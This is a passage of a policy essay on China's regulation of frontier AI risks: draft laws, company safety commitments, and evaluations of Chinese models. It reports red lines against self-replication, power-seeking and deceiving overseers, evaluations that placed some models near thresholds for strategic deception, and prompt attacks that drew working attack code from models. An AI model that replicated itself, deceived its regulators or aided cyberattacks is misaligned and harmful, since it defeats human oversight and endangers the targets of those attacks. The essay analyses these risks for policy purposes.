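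The position of scholars at Zhang's university has shifted since 2024. AI Safety in China reports that in 2026 they published an article arguing that AI's risks are shifting from "localized and controllable" to "systemic and extreme". They want frontier safety standards, warning systems, emergency procedures and accountability for extreme risks. Many of their guest experts also worked on the CASS model law, so the two camps may be converging. If they are, the open-source exemption is the part of the 2024 text that most needs rewriting.

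### A newer draft from Zhejiang

AI Safety in China's mid-October 2026 briefing covered new expert drafts of an AI law. Zhejiang University had released one on 24 September. The draft has 99 articles, cut from 174, and classifies AI by the task people give it. Sun Xiaoxia, who heads the university's digital law institute, theorizes that risk comes from a mismatch between what the system can do, how reliable its judgment is and how much the task matters. Red Star News's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布* (2026) quotes Sun as saying that risk does not come from how powerful a machine is.

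This is a sensible way to regulate a diagnostic tool, and parts of it suit agents well. The drafters grade a system's ability to act by how autonomous it is, what tools it can access, how long it can run and whether it can change its digital or physical surroundings. They want developers to assess an agent together with its tools and permissions, and to reassess it after changes. Critical infrastructure would need a way for people to take over without relying on the AI, and a non-AI backup for key functions. These measures would limit the damage from some losses of control.

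In deliberate misuse, by contrast, a model can be well matched to its task and dangerous because it is so capable, as when it reliably breaks into a hospital's network on an attacker's orders. Yet 杨 reports that the drafters forbid regulators to base high-impact status, market access or liability solely on a model's size, its computing power or a single overall score. Size and compute are crude measures, but regulators often know them before anyone has tested a model, so they are useful for deciding which models to test first. The draft would still let officials use them alongside other evidence.

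The draft's four absolute prohibitions cover the exploitation of vulnerable people, systems built mainly for emotional or cognitive manipulation, unauthorised social scoring that restricts people's rights, and non-military systems that choose and physically attack targets. None covers cyberattacks or help with making pathogens. Providers of open-source models who supply documentation and risk warnings would generally not be jointly liable, unless they deliberately hid a serious defect or took a real part in illegal use. The exception for hidden defects would discourage a laboratory from concealing a known hacking ability, but it could also discourage the laboratory from testing for one unless the law made testing compulsory.

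The drafters visited more than 20 companies and asked mainly about obstacles to growth and overseas expansion, which helps explain these choices. According to Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026), the draft responds to business complaints about duplicated compliance work, the burden on smaller firms and too many procedures before launch. Those complaints are probably justified for ordinary AI products, but frontier risks most need a check before launch or publication.

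### From a named bill to "healthy development"

The State Council listed a draft AI law among the bills it was preparing for the legislature in 2023 and 2024. In 2025, planners no longer named the bill and wrote more vaguely of legislation for AI's "healthy development". When lawmakers then added an AI clause to the Cybersecurity Law, AI Safety in China interpreted this as part of a strategy of putting AI provisions into existing laws instead of passing a separate AI law.

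Zhang Linghan thinks lawmaking was evolving, not stalled. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal scholar at CASS, gives reasons for this view in Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). He describes a deliberate sequence in which China first writes small, fast rules for particular problems, learns from court cases and local experiments, and passes a unified law when conditions are ripe. 瞭望's *AI立法地方探路* (2026) likewise presents local AI laws as trial runs for more forward-looking safety regulation. This account fits the rules on algorithms, generative AI and facial recognition, which arrived one at a time. It is less convincing for frontier risks, because China has no sector rule on dangerous capabilities that lawmakers could learn from when drafting a later law.

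A comprehensive AI law returned to the Chinese government's agenda in 2026. The State Council's plan in May called for faster work on "comprehensive" legislation for AI's healthy development. The legislature's more cautious plan, published the same day, said that officials should research and draft legislation and that the Standing Committee would schedule a review as circumstances allowed. In July the spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, spoke of speeding up the AI law itself. Caixin reported that on 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the same agency, promised faster progress on "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Wang also wanted safety standards and ethical rules for AI's whole life cycle, which could apply to training and internal use.

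A law therefore looks more likely than it did a year ago, though its content is still undecided. The planning agency's prominence gives some reason to expect a law that favours industry, because promoting economic development is a large part of the agency's job. A team from the agency met the Zhejiang drafters in July to discuss their approach.

### Should China legislate now?

The case for a law now rests largely on legal rank. The CAC's interim measures are departmental rules, and China's Administrative Licensing Law does not let ministries create permits through such rules, so only a higher-ranking measure could require a laboratory to get permission before training or publishing a model. A statute could also settle who is responsible. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *人工智能立法*, count an unclear regulator and rigid methods among the five main problems in China's AI legislation. They want an explicit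 safety floor but warn that treating everything as a security matter would hurt industry. Even Zhi wants to raise filing, transparency and safety assessment to a higher legal level eventually.

Zhi argues that lawmakers should first understand how AI develops, how industry uses it and how well current rules work. Otherwise, a comprehensive law may end up as empty principles. Li Xueyao, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University whose name also appears among the model law's authors, wants a restrained law confined to regulation. 杨 quotes Li's warnings against "superstition" about risk tiers and "worship" of hard law. The Zhejiang draft partly supports this worry. Its whole scheme depends on testing a system's reliability and deciding how large a gap counts as a mismatch, but Sun admits that the drafters still have to work out how to do both.

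These are strong reasons not to write technical detail into a statute, but much weaker reasons to deny regulators the power to demand a test or halt a release. Nobody knows which capability will look most dangerous in two years, which is a reason to give an authority the power in advance to decide, and to change its mind. Zhi also says that China already has a preliminary system of risk control covering AI's full chain and full cycle, which is hard to accept given the gap in the rules on internal use.

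In the same Legal Daily interview, Dai Xin of Peking University suggests combining law with agility through a framework law. It would set out which values and interests developers must consider, who decides each kind of question and by what procedure, and it would allow trial and error as long as minimum safety requirements were met. For frontier risks, such a law could name one authority, require capability tests before internal use and before publication, and let that authority stop either. Regulators could revise the tests and thresholds every few months, much as Xue Lan's case for agility recommends. The burden on industry would be small if the duties applied only to the few laboratories near the frontier.

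China would not need a comprehensive law to introduce a permit requirement. The State Council could create one by administrative regulation, or lawmakers could amend the Cybersecurity Law again. Either route would avoid tying frontier safety to disputes over copyright, employment and insurance, any of which could delay a comprehensive bill. A comprehensive law would carry more authority and last longer, but a regulation requiring permits would do more to address frontier risks than a comprehensive law that exempted open-source models.

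## Do Chinese developers manage frontier risks without being compelled to?

Chinese developers have started to manage frontier risks voluntarily, but they started late and have disclosed little. In 2026 Z.ai held back a model's weights for two weeks because the model was good at hacking, and ByteDance set up a team to work on severe risks. But the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July and found that none of the three Chinese ones had published a frontier safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold.

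China's current approach depends heavily on these voluntary choices. ChinAI, Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations, summarised an interview with Zhang Linghan, who led the Scholars' Proposal. According to the summary, Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government".

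### The scientists' five red lines

Chinese scientists helped to write a demanding standard for developers. In March 2024 Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, and Zeng Yi, who now heads a Beijing institute for AI safety, met Western scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The scientists agreed on five red lines:

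- **Replication and improvement:** no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless humans explicitly approve and assist. This covers exact copies and new systems of similar or greater ability.
- **Power-seeking:** no system should act to increase its own power and influence unduly.
- **Weapons:** no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or to violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
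- **Cyberattacks:** no system should be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- **Deception:** no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its likelihood or capability of crossing the other four lines.

Most of these red lines limit what a system is able to do, so a developer can test for them before release. The line on power-seeking is harder to test because it concerns what a system does and what counts as "unduly". The scientists said developers should demonstrate convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines. They did not expect goodwill to be enough, so they also asked governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds.

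The idea had some official support. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) notes that Premier Li Qiang had spoken at Davos that January of red lines that AI must not cross. But nobody turned the five lines into a Chinese rule, and Anthropic's Mythos has probably already crossed the one on cyberattacks, if that line limits what a model can do. The Future of Life Institute describes how Mythos found thousands of unknown software flaws and wrote working exploits without human guidance, sometimes for under $50 a run.

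### Shanghai AI Lab's yellow and red thresholds

The Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed laboratory, has done the most to turn red lines into a procedure. In 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed the "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety and capability should advance in step, along the diagonal of a graph that plots one against the other. By this standard, a developer whose safety lags behind capability for long is taking too much risk, and one whose safety is far ahead is giving up useful progress. Despite its name, this is a principle, not a legal or scientific law. Safety and capability have no common unit of measurement, so a developer can't use the 45° line to determine whether a particular model is safe enough.

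The thresholds in the laboratory's risk management framework are more useful. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the laboratory published the framework with Concordia AI during the 2025 World AI Conference, along with the results of its own evaluations. The evaluators covered cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI systems, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between systems. They considered a model's abilities, where it would be deployed, and who or what might cause harm.

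A yellow line is an early warning and a red line is an intolerable threshold. Together they create three zones:

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green: below the yellow line | Deploy as normal and keep monitoring |
| Yellow: between the two lines | Strengthen safeguards and restrict deployment |
| Red: past the red line | Suspend development, deployment or both |

A red-zone test result means "stop", and China's binding AI rules have no equivalent. In the 2025 evaluations, no model reached the red zone, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were in the yellow zone for self-replication or strategic deception. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and the evaluators could not rule out that most were also in it for biological and chemical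 risks.

These results were reassuring about mid-2025 but are weak evidence about the end of 2026. Later in 2025, researchers from the laboratory and two other institutions built PACEbench, a more realistic hacking test, and tried it on seven frontier models. AI Safety in China reports that none of the models got past real defences such as web application firewalls, and that the researchers saw no significant real-world threat yet. Within a year, Z.ai considered one of its own models dangerous enough to delay. A yellow line is useful only if someone tests each new model against it, and no Chinese company is required to run those tests.

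### Company promises

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a set of safety commitments organised by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body close to the government. They promised to set up teams to manage risk, red-team their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about their models' limits, and support research on frontier safety. The commitments set no capability threshold, and a company that breaks them faces no penalty.

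Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment saw in these promises "a surprising consensus" between leading developers in China and the West. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, objects that the Communist Party's political goals constrain Chinese companies, and that the state's idea of AI safety differs from that of freer societies. *The State of AI Safety in China* explains that the Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also covers AI security, so a company could honour much of its promise by protecting data and filtering content. In 2024 Concordia found that industry associations were concentrating on those subjects.

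The record since then gives the sceptics more support. DeepSeek was absent from a second round of commitments in 2025, according to AI Frontiers. Some Chinese companies had also signed the international commitments from the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, which required each signatory to publish a safety framework with thresholds for intolerable risk. By October 2025 none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled these commitments, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too. At least 12 companies worldwide had frontier safety frameworks by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the American evaluation group METR, compares the policies of 12 companies, none of them from mainland China.

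In February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a further set of commitments on the safety of agents, AI Safety in China reports. This at least brought the promises closer to the systems that worry regulators most. But when the Future of Life Institute collected its evidence, up to 3 June 2026, the Chinese companies still scored badly. Seven experts, including Zeng Yi, awarded the grades. A selection shows how the Chinese companies compare:

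| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The index partly measures disclosure, and Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey, so they may do more internally than their grades reflect. The reviewers did credit Z.ai for its incident response and its measures against threats from internal use, and Alibaba for disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

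Companies outside China have the same problem. An American company and a French one also failed, and the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. Publishing a framework therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will keep to it. But outsiders could see those companies retreat because the original pledges were public and fairly specific. DeepSeek has never announced a threshold, so a similar retreat would be hard to detect.

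The reviewers' most damaging criticism of the Chinese companies is that deferring entirely to government guidance amounts to "complete passivity" as a strategy for existential safety. They also wrote that the Chinese ratings mostly reflect the regulatory environment. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* similarly describes laboratories that treat safety as compliance rather than a research priority, and adds that a shortage of computing power hurts their testing. In a November 2025 news report listed by AI Safety in China, researchers from DeepSeek and Alibaba endorsed China's "misunderstood" regulatory framework.

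Developers could reasonably defer to the government if it had told them which dangerous capabilities to test for and when to stop. It has not, so they are waiting for instructions from regulators who are relying on them to use their own judgment.

### New precautions in 2026

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the best evidence that this is changing. On 14 August the company warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and said it would therefore delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that Z.ai published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks and used the delay for safety evaluation with vetted security partners.

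Z.ai tested for a specific danger, told the public about it and changed its release plan, which is much of what a frontier safety framework is supposed to achieve. China's AI rules required none of this. The two-week delay also gives defenders some time to find and fix flaws. But the protection was temporary, because Z.ai could no longer withdraw access to the model once it had released the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic make organisations register before using their most capable hacking models, and can withdraw access later.

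AI Safety in China reported in October that Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has also limited the use of its Kimi models for cyberattacks. These limits, like other controls on a hosted service, do little to prevent the misuse of downloaded copies.

On 14 October ByteDance's research unit, Seed, announced that it was hiring ten researchers in Beijing, Shanghai and San Jose for a new Alignment & Preparedness department. 凤凰网's *字节跳动Seed成立AGI安全新部门，全球招募10位研究员* (2026) describes three areas of work. The department will write rules for model behaviour and build a safety evaluation system. It will develop safety training for every stage of a model's creation, partly by having models attack one another. It will also look for ways to monitor, block and trace risks nobody has yet identified.

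Tech Times UK's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Launches Global Hiring Drive for AI Safety Experts* (2026) reports that the safety team will get computing power comparable to that of the teams building frontier models, and that Seed plans independent evaluations. The state-backed newspaper The Paper said the department would address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. According to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks*, The Paper also called Seed the first Chinese frontier laboratory to set up such a department. Ten researchers is a small start for a company of ByteDance's size, but the computing power could matter more than the headcount if testing would otherwise compete with training for scarce chips.

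Seed's stated reason is that safety and alignment now determine whether a company can deploy its models at scale. That is a real commercial incentive, since few businesses will buy an agent that deletes their files or leaks their data. The incentive is much weaker for biological misuse, because most victims would not be customers and a model that refuses more questions may only frustrate scientists. Developers will therefore probably do more voluntarily to make agents reliable than to keep their models from helping people make weapons.

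### What tests of the models show

Concordia AI runs the broadest Chinese effort to measure frontier risks from outside the developers. At its 2025 launch, Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tracked models from 15 leading developers worldwide in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Each model gets a capability score and a safety score, the latter based on tests such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index, on which capable models with weak safeguards rank as the riskiest.

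The first report found that the highest index to date had risen over the previous year by 31 per cent for cyberattacks, 38 per cent for biology, 17 per cent for chemistry and 50 per cent for loss of control. Cyber, biological and chemical risk spiked early and then declined in DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax models, while it stayed low throughout in the GPT and Claude families. The biological risk of Tencent's Hunyuan models rose steeply.

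By May 2026, safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated, according to Concordia's first-quarter report, published by AI Safety in China. In August, Concordia announced that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. This warning is serious, but it covers developers worldwide and does not by itself show that Chinese developers are worse. Concordia also launched a second version of the platform in July, and any change in the tests would make the new scores harder to compare with earlier ones.

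The loss-of-control figures need the most caution. Concordia has used honesty tests as an early warning, reasoning that a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This is sensible, but a model that answers honestly in a test could still escape its operators' control during a long task with access to tools.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has tested Chinese models more closely for cyberattack misuse. In 2025 it examined 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai and two from DeepSeek. It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. AI Safety in China reports that non-experts obtained functional attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without modification. Against more advanced prompt attacks,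 the models refused less than 40 per cent of the time.

These numbers show that the safeguards were weak, but not how much the models helped. Some of the code may already have been available online, and producing malware is far easier than breaking into a defended network. CAICT also usually publishes its results without naming the models, so customers can't avoid the two high-risk ones.

In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its benchmark. But AI Safety in China found that the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only part of the new list. Companies register voluntarily for the tests and receive certificates, according to ChinAI, so a developer with a worrying model can easily avoid them. CAICT had earlier ranked loss of control as a "medium-low" priority in a report, because it judged the harm very severe but unlikely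 in the near term.

The harshest assessment is *Red Lines* (Remler 2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It reviewed public benchmarks, company documents and threat reports on seven leading Chinese developers, and found no Chinese technical paper that mentioned testing a model for biological risks. Yet DeepSeek-R1 scored 38.6 per cent on text questions in a virology test on which human experts averaged 22.6 per cent. Answering laboratory questions well is not the same as producing a weapon, and Remler accepts that the risk of misuse remains unclear, but the score is a good reason to test further.

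He also found that safeguards could collapse from one model to the next. As the companies moved to reasoning models, the refusal rate on a set of harmful biology questions fell from 98 per cent to 6 per cent for Tencent's Hunyuan models and from 96 per cent to 7 per cent for ByteDance's Doubao models. The rates recovered after public benchmarks exposed the fall. Remler concludes that Chinese developers patch their models to match published scores instead of building safety into them.

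That may be right, but the same episode suggests that developers fix failures when outsiders publish them and name the company. If so, CAICT could improve safety considerably, without any new law, by naming companies in its results. However, companies may fix only what the benchmark measures.

CNAS writes for American policymakers and treats Chinese AI as a threat to the United States, so it has little incentive to give Chinese companies the benefit of the doubt. Its comparison of hacking scores also mixes tests, some run by Concordia, that used different software and different numbers of tasks. The large falls in refusal rates are more convincing than the small gaps between countries. Even a high refusal rate offers limited reassurance about open-weight models because, as Remler points out, removing the safeguards costs little.

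### Are Chinese models too far behind to matter?

Some people discount all of this because American models are more capable and will reach any dangerous threshold first. There was decent evidence for a large gap in early 2026. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said then that the gap might be widening, and Remler cites an estimate that, without exports of advanced chips, American computing capacity would be more than ten times China's. In April the best Chinese models still needed human guidance for complex, multi-step exploits, but Remler expected them to move past that stage in 2026.

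The gap then narrowed quickly. In June Z.ai's GLM-5.2 drew praise for matching the agentic capabilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) placed it in the top three on the Vals Index, a ranking of model performance, behind two Claude models. By August Axios was describing GLM-5.3 as nearly as good at hacking as American AI. Rankings can overstate the ability of models tuned for them, and the best Chinese models are still behind, but only by some months.

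A lag also matters less than it seems to. As Remler argues, a model can do the same damage to a hospital's network whether or not a better model exists in California. American companies can require users of their most dangerous models to register, and can monitor what they do. But if a Chinese company openly releases a model with similar capabilities six months later, attackers whom the American companies turned away can download it. Defenders can use the open model too, but a small hospital may take much longer than six months to repair its systems.

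Beijing has so far accepted this risk. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers from the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. They may have been right about those three models. The lag also helps an agile regulator, because American test results show several months in advance what Chinese models will be able to do. Chinese developers get the same notice, so they have little excuse for publishing a model's weights without first testing for those capabilities.
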